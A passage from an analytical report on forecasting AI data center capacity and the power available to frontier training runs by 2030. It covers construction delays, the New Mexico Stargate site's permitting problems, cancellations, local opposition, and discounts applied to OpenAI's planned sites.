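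The objection seems at least partly right, judging by Sightline's own numbers. If 30–50% of the 16 gigawatts were late, 8 to 11 gigawatts would still open in 2026. Only 5 were under construction in February, so another 3 to 6 that had only been announced would have to be built and opened by the end of the year, but Sightline says construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. The most likely explanation is that Sightline had missed some construction.

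The firms also treat unstarted projects differently. When a developer promises a 2026 opening but has built nothing, Sightline counts the capacity as due in 2026 and probably late. SemiAnalysis puts it in 2028 or later, so its forecast doesn't change when the promised date passes. One of its examples is Data City, a 5-gigawatt campus that was supposed to have 300 megawatts running in 2026 and shows no sign of construction. Another is a 1.2-gigawatt campus in San Marcos, Texas. Its developer, Cloudburst, promised only 50 megawatts in 2026, but some public estimates list all 1.2 gigawatts for that year.

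A forecaster needs a discount that fits how the list of projects was compiled. Sightline's 30–50% figure may suit a list drawn from press releases, but applying it to Epoch AI's total would subtract unstarted projects that Epoch's database never included.

Both sides agree that delays are worse among new builders. Olivia Wang, a research analyst at Sightline, told Latitude Media that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer companies. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a New Jersey site that DataOne, a developer with no earlier American project, is building for the cloud company Nebius. DataOne promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025. By mid-December about 25 were running, and the first 50-megawatt building had taken 10 or 11 months instead of the planned four. Knuhtsen and colleagues still call that very fast by industry standards, so a delay can reflect an ambitious schedule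 rather than slow construction.

Experience helps less at the largest campuses. According to Latitude Media, QTS, an established developer, still had about a quarter of its nearly 5-gigawatt pipeline under construction after promising to open it by the end of 2025. Meta had built many data centers before Prometheus, but finished tents there had no electricity. The campuses that matter most for the largest training runs often need new power plants, which few data center companies have built.

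### What had opened by mid-2026

Full-year counts for 2026 won't exist until 2027. The best test so far is SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, which revisits a project list dated 8 September 2025. The list had 168 projects, totaling 11 gigawatts, due by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 gigawatts opened on time.

Half of the listed capacity was late, but SynMax found another 5.3 gigawatts online at projects added to its database after September 2025, which made up nearly all of the difference. Altogether, between 10 and 11 gigawatts came online, close to the total originally listed.

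Much of the dispute between Sightline and SemiAnalysis arises because developers miss a large share of their announced dates, as Sightline says, but total capacity doesn't fall by the same share, as SemiAnalysis says. Projects that aren't on the list yet can partly make up for these delays in a forecast of the industry's total compute. They help less in a forecast of the largest training run, because an unlisted 50-megawatt building doesn't replace a gigawatt campus that opens a year late.

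SynMax estimated each project's completion date, and 100 projects had a reported date earlier than its median estimate. Two thirds of those 100 missed the reported date, with an average shift of 192 days. For 12 projects, the reported date was earlier than SynMax thought physically possible, and 11 of them missed it. SynMax was evaluating its own product, and its estimates are for the end of construction, which can come before the chips are running.

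Forecasts for the whole of 2026 still differ widely. SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* attributes the 21-gigawatt forecast for the United States to SemiAnalysis. It subtracts 2 gigawatts for projects that had not yet cleared their land and several more for projects that would have to beat its median dates. Sightline's figures imply only 8 to 11 gigawatts worldwide, less than SynMax expects in the United States alone.

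The 10 to 11 gigawatts that SynMax counted presumably opened over about ten months, a pace of roughly 13 gigawatts a year. That pace would have to rise a little to reach SynMax's range and by more than half to reach 21 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis says deliveries are accelerating, but SynMax's range looks more likely than 21. Sightline's total is almost certainly too low.

SynMax and SemiAnalysis agree that most of the delay comes before anyone clears the land. In the same note, SynMax writes that projects already under construction are on schedule. It had tracked just under 35 gigawatts of projects that cleared land after April 2025, which it considers nearly all the capacity that can open through 2027. Cleared land is a useful sign that a project is real, but it doesn't guarantee that the project will get electricity.

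### The New Mexico Stargate site

Project Jupiter, the 2.2-gigawatt Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is well funded but may open years late. Stack Infrastructure, a developer owned by the investment firm Blue Owl, is building it for Oracle, which will supply the computing to OpenAI. The campus will generate its own electricity from gas, so it needs a gas pipeline and an air permit for the power plant. The original public schedule had the site operating in the fourth quarter of 2026.

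The project's first problem was its air permit. The original plan had two separate gas plants, with proposed limits of 248.9 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just below the 250 tons of pollution at which a plant faces a stricter federal review. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the state's environment department calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and doubted it could enforce limits so close to the threshold. In March 2026, after more than 7,000 public comments, the department ordered a hearing and moved its target date from April to July.

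Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in late April and applied to use fuel cells instead, which would emit about 37 tons. Lopez (2026) reported in *Oracle changes power plan for Project Jupiter data center to lower emissions* that the fuel cells also replaced the planned diesel generators. The change dealt with the pollution limit but restarted the review, and fuel cells, like turbines, need gas.

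A notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes the pipeline as about 18 miles long and 24 inches wide. It would carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day. That is about 4.9 gigawatts of heat, or roughly 2.4 gigawatts of electricity at 50% efficiency, so the entire campus depends on this one pipeline. The contract required the pipeline to be in service by 15 August 2026.

The pipeline company, Transwestern, needed permission from federal and state authorities. New Mexico's land office refused in March to let it cross state land. KANW's *Federal regulatory staff protest proposed New Mexico pipeline for data center* (2026) reported that staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) objected in April to the company's request for fast approval. Transwestern still lacked a sign-off from the state's historic preservation office at the May deadline, so FERC began a full review. The commission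 asked for routes that avoid state land, and Transwestern answered that no workable one existed.

The Interior Department approved 16 miles of the pipeline's route across federal land after a 14-day environmental review, according to Grant County Beat. New Mexico then turned down a second request to cross state land. In August the pipeline's owner moved the expected start of service to February 2027, according to KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026).

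On 10 June, Oracle told investors that it would deliver capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027. Eight days later, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published a base case in which the site first gets power in 2029.

In September, Oracle sent Blue Owl's developer a force majeure notice, which a company uses to excuse itself from contract terms because of events beyond its control. Oracle said the data center project was still on schedule. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) gives the planned opening as 2028. The 2027 date may refer to the first buildings and the 2028 date to the full site, since Epoch AI projects completion in late 2028.

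A source told Reuters that Oracle cannot end the lease under any circumstances. The notice only lets Oracle pay the lower development-stage rent for longer. The lease is therefore good evidence that Oracle will want the campus finished, but it doesn't help much in predicting when the campus will open.

Project Jupiter's air permit was still undecided at the end of October. D’Ammassa (2026), in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*, gave 19 October as the hearing date. Three days before that date, Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%* announced another change to the power plant's design. Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) reported that the site faced another delayed permit proceeding. Two weeks later, Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over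 tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called the timeline unrealistic and found that neither the state nor the hearing officer would rule on it.

Oracle's June date now looks very unlikely. Even the pipeline's owner doesn't expect gas before February 2027, and the owner still needs approval to build. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 2029 is plausible but may be too pessimistic, because a deal with the state over a short stretch of land could remove the main obstacle. The owner also plans a branch from a larger pipeline along nearly the same route, though that needs approval too.

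For a training run that must start by mid-June 2030, the difference between early and late 2029 matters more than the difference between 2027 and 2028. Abilene added about 80 megawatts of facility power a month after its first building opened. At that pace, New Mexico would have about 1.5 gigawatts by mid-June 2030 if it started in January 2029, but only 0.6 if it started that December. It could grow faster if most of the buildings are finished when the gas arrives.

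### Canceled and reassigned projects

When one company drops a site, another may take it over. In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped their plan to expand the Abilene campus from 1.2 to about 2 gigawatts. In its newsletter, Sightline Climate blamed disagreements over financing, OpenAI's frequent changes to its forecasts of its computing needs, and a winter outage that damaged the cooling system. Sightline co-founder Mark Taylor added that Nvidia would be selling Rubin chips by the time the expansion opened, and that OpenAI would rather put those in a data center designed for them.

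Taylor counted the decision as the "very public cancellation" that Sightline had predicted for 2026, but Microsoft took the adjoining site instead. Lockwood puts the six unbuilt buildings there at 700 megawatts. Epoch AI lists a plan at 900 megawatts, about 1.3 times as much, so Lockwood's figure could be the IT power of the same plan.

The planned capacity therefore still counts toward the industry's total, but it moves from OpenAI to Microsoft in a forecast by company. The largest training run OpenAI could do at Abilene alone is a little over half the size it would have been with the expansion. Oracle's commitment to provide OpenAI with 4.5 gigawatts elsewhere didn't change.

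Stargate's halted projects abroad look more like cancellations. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026), written by analysts at the research firm GlobalData, reports that the Stargate partners halted planned data centers in the United Kingdom and Norway, and mentions no replacement tenants. These projects were small compared with the American sites, so losing them makes little difference to the largest training run OpenAI could do.

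The delay to OpenAI's project in Georgia was much shorter. Skibell (2026), in *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*, reported that state regulators had doubts about a 25-year power contract. The utility postponed the start of the contract by 12 days, to 26 August, to avoid a formal objection that would have delayed it by 30 days. Twelve days is a minor delay for a project that takes years to build, though a later refusal would have been a serious setback.

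News stories often combine delays like this one with cancellations. In October the Financial Times cited a count by RegLayer, a regulation-tracking firm, of at least 47 large American projects in trouble in 2026. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) describes them as delayed, withdrawn or not approved, while *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) says all 47 had fallen through. The broader description is safer, and it makes 47 an upper limit on cancellations among the projects RegLayer counted.

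In February, Sightline's database listed only nine of its 777 projects, or about 1%, as cancelled. Some of the others may never be built either, since a developer can leave a dead project on its website for years. GlobalData found that 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025 had not reached construction by June 2026. It rated only 31 of those 526 as highly likely to reach construction and another 387 as moderately likely. Many of the 526 were less than a year old, so it was too early to call them failures. The 149 projects from 2023 that had still not broken ground are a worse sign, because they have had longer to start.

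Analysts at the research firm Bernstein consider about 35% of planned facilities feasible, according to Christian. Applying that 35% to all of OpenAI's plans would be a mistake, because they include Abilene, which is already running, and chip orders that have no site. Whether a project goes ahead may also depend on financing. 정 reports that SB Energy, which is developing OpenAI's Ohio campus, is among the companies that have postponed or shelved a stock market listing. Anthropic may be able to leave a $45 billion contract if the cloud company Nscale can't fund its data center in West Virginia or misses the delivery deadline.

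### Local opposition

Opposition from residents and local governments stopped many more projects in 2026 than the year before, although the counts don't agree on how many.

| Count | Period in 2026 | What it covers | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | First quarter | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
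| Relae | Third quarter | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | Third quarter | Canceled after sustained opposition | – | About $130 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January to early October | Canceled after sustained opposition | – | At least $260 billion |

*Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) and *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026) report Data Center Watch's figures, which fell between the first and second quarters. Relae's count of canceled projects more than doubled, from seven in the third quarter of 2025 to 16 a year later. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that, of the 16, local governments formally denied seven and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

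Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the value of third-quarter cancellations at twice Relae's figure, even though about 40% of projects don't disclose their investment. It also reports that developers canceled about half of the projects that met local resistance during the year. The published values can be unreliable. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives the total withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as $271 million, which must mean $271 billion, because the third quarter alone came to $64 billion.

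How many gigawatts these sums represent depends on what they include. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt for a complete data center, $260 billion would pay for almost 9 gigawatts. If the developers quoted only the cost of buildings and power, about $10 billion per gigawatt, the same sum would cover 26 gigawatts. Either amount is large compared with the 14 to 16 gigawatts that SynMax expects the country to add in 2026.

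Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that almost none of the opposition to data centers affects capacity due in 2026, because opponents mostly stop projects that have no equipment, grid connection or tenant. Maine, for example, nearly passed a statewide ban but had less than 5 megawatts planned. Large operators usually try somewhere else after a refusal.

This argument is convincing for 2026 but weaker for 2030. A 2-gigawatt campus that takes three years to build has to break ground by mid-2027 to be ready for a training run in 2030, so some of the capacity for 2030 was still waiting for local approval in late 2026. A company that loses a vote and moves to another county may need another year to reach the same stage.

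Political risk has also grown since Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June. Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reported that the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faced new risk after the November midterm elections. OpenAI has major sites in all three states. Most of that capacity would probably never have been built anyway, and a new state government is more likely to block projects that haven't started than to stop construction at a site like Shackelford.

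### What a delay costs in compute

Forecasters can convert a delay into lost compute if they know how fast capacity is growing. Suppose that planned capacity doubles every T months and that every site opens d months late. On any given date, the industry has the capacity it had planned to have d months earlier. The share of the planned capacity that is running is therefore

share = 2^(−d/T)

Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months. At that rate, a four-month delay leaves 2^(−4/7), or about two thirds, of the capacity expected on a given date. The other columns below use doubling times of ten months, which is Epoch AI's figure for the largest site's power, and 20 months, which matches its slower estimate of 1.5-fold growth a year.

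| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 10 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 82% | 87% | 93% |
| 4 months | 67% | 76% | 87% |
| 6 months | 55% | 66% | 81% |
| 12 months | 30% | 44% | 66% |
| 24 months | 9% | 19% | 44% |

The same delay removes a much larger share of planned capacity when capacity is growing quickly. If growth slows before 2030, as the list of known sites suggests it might, a one-year delay would leave about two thirds of the planned capacity instead of less than a third.

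Usually only some of the capacity is late. If a fraction p of it slips by d months and the rest opens on time, the formula becomes

share = 1 − p + p × 2^(−d/T)

In SynMax's test, about half of the listed capacity was late, and projects with optimistic dates were late by a little over six months on average. If capacity doubles every ten months, these rough values imply that about 82% of the listed total would be running on a given date. The actual total was higher, at 90% or more of the listed total, because it included projects that weren't on the list.

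The formula applies to a growing group of sites, not to a single campus. If Hyperion opened in January 2029 instead of January 2028, it would have no capacity for a year and then its full capacity, possibly with newer chips, so the delay would not lower a forecast for mid-2030. But a 12-month delay at a campus due in December 2029 would remove that campus from the forecast.

Forecasters should also apply the formula only to promised dates. Epoch AI's trends in the largest site's power and computing capacity already include normal delays, because Epoch fitted them to the dates when record-setting sites actually opened or when it expects them to open. Applying the formula to these trends would count those delays twice.

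## How much of a company's capacity one training run receives

Even a campus that opens on time may contribute little to the largest training run. AI companies also need chips to serve users, run experiments and train smaller models, and they rent them at many sites from several owners. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, a figure that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats as IT power. OpenAI's flagship site at Abilene had about 0.2 gigawatts at the time.

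### How companies divide their compute

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, uses only part of the company's research and development (R&D) compute. The rest goes to smaller-scale experiments, generating synthetic training data, and models that are never released. Inference compute is separate from R&D compute.

| Company and period | Spending on compute | R&D share of compute | Final runs as a share of R&D |
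|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about 50% | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | about 60% | – |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million (R&D only) | – | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million (R&D only) | – | 12.3% |

The last column comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese AI companies that disclosed their R&D compute when they went public. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final runs of released models. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's inference spending that year at $1.8 billion. Final runs therefore took about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending.

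Inference has since taken a larger share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. R&D spending still rose from $5 billion to about $8 billion because total spending more than doubled. If final training runs still received 10% of R&D compute, their share of total compute fell to about 5%.

The Anthropic split for 2025 rests on press reports that Epoch AI collected. They put training and research at $4.1 billion and imply $2.7 billion for inference, or 60 cents for each dollar of revenue. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. At the 2025 ratio, inference alone would have cost about $7 billion, so Anthropic must have been serving users more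 cheaply. It is unclear how much that left for research.

Research also uses more inference than it used to. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measures how much OpenAI's researchers use AI coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay. Reinforcement learning also makes the categories harder to separate. The model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces those that scored well, so much of the computing goes to generating answers. Denain and Wu count reinforcement learning as part of the final run, but assume that it uses chips much less efficiently than earlier stages of training.

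A company can also choose a smaller training run while its capacity grows. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI and its partners kept adding capacity. Epoch expected training compute to return to its earlier growth and noted that the extra capacity would allow a large jump.

### From a share of spending to a share of chips

The 7% understates how many of OpenAI's chips a run would occupy, because a run doesn't last all year. If capacity stays constant,

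share of chips during the run = share of the year's compute × 365 ÷ run length in days

If all of OpenAI's 2024 spending on final training runs had gone to one 100-day run, that run would have occupied about 26% of the company's chips, or 13% if it had lasted 200 days. That spending covered several models, so the largest run probably used a smaller share.

Two other comparisons give similar results. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a frontier run occupied 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and it put OpenAI's share of that capacity at 10–15% at the end of the year. By these figures, a frontier run would have needed 17–25% of the computing capacity of a company as large as OpenAI. Abilene, where OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, had about 255,000 H100e in early 2026, equal to 15% of the 1.74 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

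These estimates aren't fully independent, since Epoch AI produced most of the inputs, but a range of 15–25% still seems reasonable for recent runs. In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI gave training a larger share, describing AI power demand as split about equally between training, experiments and inference. Their training category presumably includes smaller and unreleased models.

Denain and Wu warn that their percentages measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a final run's share of the FLOP is probably larger than its share of the spending. The share of spending is more useful for a forecast that starts from power, because it is roughly proportional to chip time and the forecaster applies utilization separately.

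### Who uses the largest campuses

OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.5 is rare evidence of where a company trained a particular model. OpenAI also says the site runs Nvidia's GB200 systems, but not how many the run used or for how long. A run that began when Abilene's second building opened, on 24 December 2025, would have reached 100 days on 3 April, within weeks of the model's release. The 7.7e26 FLOP calculated earlier for such a run is therefore close to the most Abilene could have contributed in 16-bit arithmetic.

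In the spring of 2026, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 each had more than twice Abilene's computing capacity. A forecaster who assumed that OpenAI trained its newest model at the world's largest campus would have picked the wrong site and overestimated the compute used in the run.

Colossus 2 later became the largest campus, but its owner shares it. As of August 2026, Epoch AI lists its users as SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Anthropic and Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Anthropic began using it in June. One training run could use the whole site only if two of the three companies gave up their chips.

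Anthropic's share of SpaceX's capacity could be very large. Forlini reports that between May and October 2026 Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, or about $33 billion a year. That would pay for 2.5 gigawatts at the $13 billion per gigawatt per year that Oracle charges OpenAI, but the two Colossus sites had about 1.6 gigawatts of IT power in late November. So SpaceX must be charging more than Oracle, or expecting Anthropic to take much of the capacity later, perhaps at sites SpaceX hasn't built yet.

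The lease moves capacity from forecasts for SpaceXAI to forecasts for Anthropic, though it doesn't show whether Anthropic will train models in Memphis or serve users from there. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI used about 615,000 H100e, the least of the five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks. The data centers of its parent company, SpaceX, have grown a good deal since then, but SpaceXAI can't train on chips that SpaceX has leased to competitors.

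Anthropic, for example, has a large amount of compute, but it is spread across sites. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 470,000, or 40%, were at New Carlisle. It estimates that roughly another 10% served customers who use Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and notes that a developer may be unable to move such chips to research.

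Anthropic's computing capacity may become more concentrated. The company has begun signing leases for data centers that partners will build and run for it, with rent totaling $125.2 billion over five years. At Oracle's price, that would cover about 1.9 gigawatts, though the capacity could be spread over several locations.

### Training across several campuses

A company can split a training run across several campuses if it doesn't fit on one. In the usual method, each campus holds a full copy of the model and processes different training data. At each step, each campus calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust each of the model's parameters. The campuses then exchange and average their gradients, so that every copy is adjusted in the same way before the next step.

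The network has to carry the whole gradient in about the time that one step takes:

bandwidth = size of the gradient in bits ÷ time per step

For a very large model of the late 2020s, the gradient might take up 80 terabytes and a step on a 2-gigawatt system might last 2.7 seconds. The link would then need to carry about 240 terabits per second. Storing the averaged gradients more precisely could multiply the required bandwidth by two to eight. One pair of optical fibers carries 30 to 70 terabits per second, so the link would need 4 to 70 pairs, as estimated earlier.

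Even with that much bandwidth, half of the computing time is lost if the chips wait while the gradients travel and the exchange takes as long as the calculation. The developer can process more data in each step so that exchanges happen less often, but beyond some point larger steps make training less effective. Distance matters less, because light takes only about 6 milliseconds to cover 700 miles of fiber, while a step takes several seconds.

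Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across campuses. A distant campus can generate attempts with a recent copy of the model and send back only the text and the scores. It needs updated parameters from time to time, but sending 80 terabytes of them once an hour takes less than 0.2 terabits per second, about a thousandth of what the gradient exchange needs.

Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia are roughly 700 miles apart, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes separate network layers for traffic within a rack, within a site and between sites. A manager at Microsoft described the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job".

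Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that training has changed from one job into several kinds of work, including pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and that the network between Microsoft's sites lets the company assign this work among them as needed. One site could do the pre-training while another generates data for the same model, without the two exchanging gradients at every step. The existence of the network therefore doesn't prove that Microsoft can pre-train a model across both sites at full speed.

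Epoch AI and EPRI wrote in 2025 that Google DeepMind had already trained models across multiple campuses. This shows that such training can work, but it is weaker evidence about 2030, when a run might be a hundred times larger. The loss of efficiency depends on the distance between the campuses and the size of the model, and Epoch AI and EPRI gave neither.

### When to add linked sites together

A forecaster can count the full capacity of two campuses toward one training run if the same developer will have both for the whole run, both will be open when it starts, and a dedicated high-capacity network connects them. The two Fairwater sites come closest to meeting these conditions, but in late 2026 Colossus 2 had more computing capacity than both combined, so linking campuses hadn't yet produced the largest possible cluster.

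One training run can also use more of a company's capacity when the chips are similar. Anthropic has software that assigns work to Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips across several clouds, according to Forlini. The software spreads many jobs across these chips, which is easier than making different chips work in step on one job.

If no dedicated link connects a second campus to the main one, it seems fair to count the second only toward reinforcement learning and synthetic data. New Carlisle and Amazon's two Mississippi sites belong in this group unless evidence of a link appears. If reinforcement learning took a third of a run's compute, for example, the other sites could raise the total to at most 1.5 times the main campus's pre-training compute. Sites that share only an owner or a brand, such as Stargate, shouldn't be added at all.

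### Two models of the 2030 run

In the simplest model, the 2030 run uses the full capacity of the largest campus available to one developer. In another, it uses a fraction of the developer's total capacity, on the assumption that the developer can find or link enough sites. A failed project affects the two forecasts very differently.

OpenAI's Ohio site, for example, will have about 3.5 gigawatts of IT power in mid-2030 if it grows steadily. Abilene and the five other large American Stargate sites would bring the total to about 10 gigawatts if they all opened as planned. The table leaves out Georgia, foreign sites and rented clouds, and uses a quarter of capacity as the training run's share, which is the top of the recent range.

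| What happens | Largest campus | Change | A quarter of the total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sites open as planned | 3.5 GW | – | 2.5 GW | – |
| New Mexico is canceled | 3.5 GW | 0% | 2.1 GW | −16% |
| Ohio runs a year late | 1.7 GW | −51% | 2.1 GW | −18% |
| Ohio is canceled | 1.6 GW | −55% | 1.6 GW | −35% |
| Every site is a fifth smaller | 2.8 GW | −20% | 2.0 GW | −20% |

In the campus model, only canceling the largest site changes the forecast, which falls to the size of the next largest. In the company-share model, every cancellation lowers the forecast in proportion to the site's share of total capacity, so the industry's average cancellation rate is a reasonable discount. Applying that rate to the campus model would be a mistake, because a single campus usually either opens in time or doesn't, and a forecaster needs the probability that the specific campus will.

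If the Ohio campus failed, the largest remaining campus might be Microsoft's in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to have about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power. The loss for the largest run by any company would then be about a third instead of more than half.

The share of a company's capacity that goes to one run is a larger weakness in the company-share model. With 10 gigawatts of capacity, a 15% share gives the run 1.5 gigawatts and a 50% share gives it 5, a difference larger than the effect of any cancellation in the table. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, nearly as fast as frontier training compute has grown, so runs could get much bigger without taking a larger share. If capacity grows more slowly before 2030, a company will have to give its largest run a bigger share or accept slower growth in training compute.

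The published forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts for one training run implies a bigger share of a company's capacity than 15–25%. Epoch AI and EPRI thought the world could plausibly have more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030. OpenAI recently had 10–15% of the world's computing, and a company with that share of 100 gigawatts would have 10 to 15 gigawatts. If its largest run received 15–25% of that, the run would draw roughly 1.5 to 4 gigawatts. A 16-gigawatt run would need more than the company's entire capacity.

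A forecaster can calculate the training run's power under both models and use the lower result, unless there is good evidence that the developer can link its sites. In the example, the run gets 2.5 gigawatts if everything opens as planned, and the Ohio campus alone could host it. If that campus opens a year late, its 1.7 gigawatts become the limit.

How much a cancellation shrinks the largest training run also depends on its cause. A company that loses a site to local opposition can protect its largest run by cutting experiments, so the run may shrink less than total capacity does. If the company is short of money, it will probably keep the chips that serve paying customers and cut training first, and the run could shrink by more than either model predicts.

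## Combining the discounts into an estimate for 2030

The power available to a training run in 2030 depends on how much of a developer's planned capacity opens in time, what it adds at new sites, and how much of the total it gives to one run:

company capacity = sum over sites of (planned IT power × share expected to be running) + capacity at sites not yet announced

power for the run = company capacity × share given to one run

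If the resulting power exceeds the capacity of the developer's biggest campus, that capacity is the limit unless the developer can link several campuses. Forecasters then convert the power to FLOP in the usual way. OpenAI is the example here because its sites are the best documented. The deadline is mid-June 2030 because a 200-day training run must start by then to finish that year.

### A discount for each stage

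The percentages below are judgments about how much of a site's planned capacity will be running by the deadline.

| Stage in December 2026 | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 95–100% | 97% |
| Under construction by an experienced builder | 70–95% | 85% |
| Permitted, with equipment ordered | 40–80% | 60% |
| Merely announced | 10–35% | 20% |

A developer can still lose capacity that is already running. For example, a court could shut down the turbines at Colossus 2, or a rental contract could end before 2030, though neither kind of loss is common.

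Sites under construction usually open late, but most are scheduled early enough to absorb a delay. The five sites Epoch AI forecast in 2025 have delays of two to about fourteen months, and a campus due at the end of 2028 could open 17 months late and still count toward the 2030 estimate. The discount is mostly for more serious problems, such as a redesign like Microsoft's in Wisconsin. A first-time builder should get a lower figure, perhaps 60–70%.

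A project with permits and equipment but no construction has much less room for delay, because on a three-year schedule it has to break ground by mid-2027. Developers also shrink projects at this stage, as Crusoe did at Goodnight.

For projects that are merely announced, the best starting point is Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Uptime, which certifies data centers, expects half of the proposed campuses above 100 megawatts to be built and half of those to reach their planned power, and concludes that a quarter of the planned power will come into use. That looks slightly low, since a campus that stops short of its full size still uses some power. But there are two reasons to go below 25% for mid-2030. Uptime's sample goes back to 2021, so it presumably includes projects that were well under way, and its estimate has no deadline.

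Other estimates are a little higher. Bernstein considered about 35% of planned facilities feasible. The energy analytics firm Wood Mackenzie counted 241 gigawatts in the American pipeline at the end of 2025, with a third of the projects under active development (Munis, 2026, *‘A bend in the trajectory’*). Wood Mackenzie's analyst expected that many of the rest would never get built.

Applied to OpenAI's sites, the middle discounts give:

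| Stage | Sites | Planned IT power by mid-June 2030 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | Abilene, and capacity OpenAI used elsewhere at the end of 2025 | 2.5 GW | 2.4 GW |
| Under construction | Shackelford, Michigan, Port Washington, Milam | 4.2 GW | 3.6 GW |
| Permitted, with equipment ordered | New Mexico, Ohio | 5.1 GW | 3.1 GW |
| Merely announced | Georgia | 3.2 GW | 0.6 GW |
| **Total** | | **15.0 GW** | **9.7 GW** |

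Two of these placements are debatable. The New Mexico project is under construction, but it is placed one stage lower because it has neither gas nor an air permit. The Ohio project has a 20-year lease and Nvidia's guarantee, which is more than most unbuilt projects have, but only 3.5 of its 8 gigawatts would be open by the deadline even if it stays on schedule. The low and high discounts give totals of 7.7 and 11.7 gigawatts.

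### Capacity that nobody has announced yet

A forecaster who only discounts known sites assumes that companies will start no other sites in time for the forecast year. That is reasonable for 2027 but not for 2030, since no site in Epoch AI's June 2026 list had a projected date later than April 2028.

New sites also appear quickly. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, it named Hyperion and Fairwater as two future campuses that would have more computing capacity than Colossus 2. By June it also expected Cedar Rapids and Goodnight to pass Colossus 2 in late 2027. It expected OpenAI's campus in the United Arab Emirates, which was not among the first 13 sites, to reach 2 million H100e by January 2028. Its first records for the Michigan and Port Washington sites date from December 2025 and January 2026.

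Construction times give a rough size for the addition. Suppose a campus gets its first chips 16 months after land clearing, as New Carlisle and Abilene did, and grows steadily to full size at 36 months. The deadline is 42 months after December 2026. Campuses started in the first 6 of those months will be complete by then, those started in the next 20 will be half finished on average, and those started later will have no chips. The addition therefore equals 6 + 20 ÷ 2 = 16 months of new starts. At xAI's pace, with first chips after 8 months and full size after 24, it equals 26 months.

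These build times are approximate because Epoch AI dates each milestone by the first image or document that shows it. By then, a site listed as passing one gigawatt may already have 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts.

Construction has begun on about 6.6 gigawatts of IT power at OpenAI's six large Stargate sites since May 2024, or 2.6 gigawatts a year. Sixteen months at that rate would add 3.5 gigawatts. However, many of OpenAI's next starts will probably be at the Ohio and Georgia sites, which the table already counts. Halving the figure to avoid double counting, then applying the construction discount, leaves 1.5 gigawatts. The high case keeps the full rate of new starts, assumes OpenAI builds at xAI's pace, and adds 5.4 gigawatts. The low case adds nothing, as might happen if OpenAI ran short of money.

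### Whether the money will last

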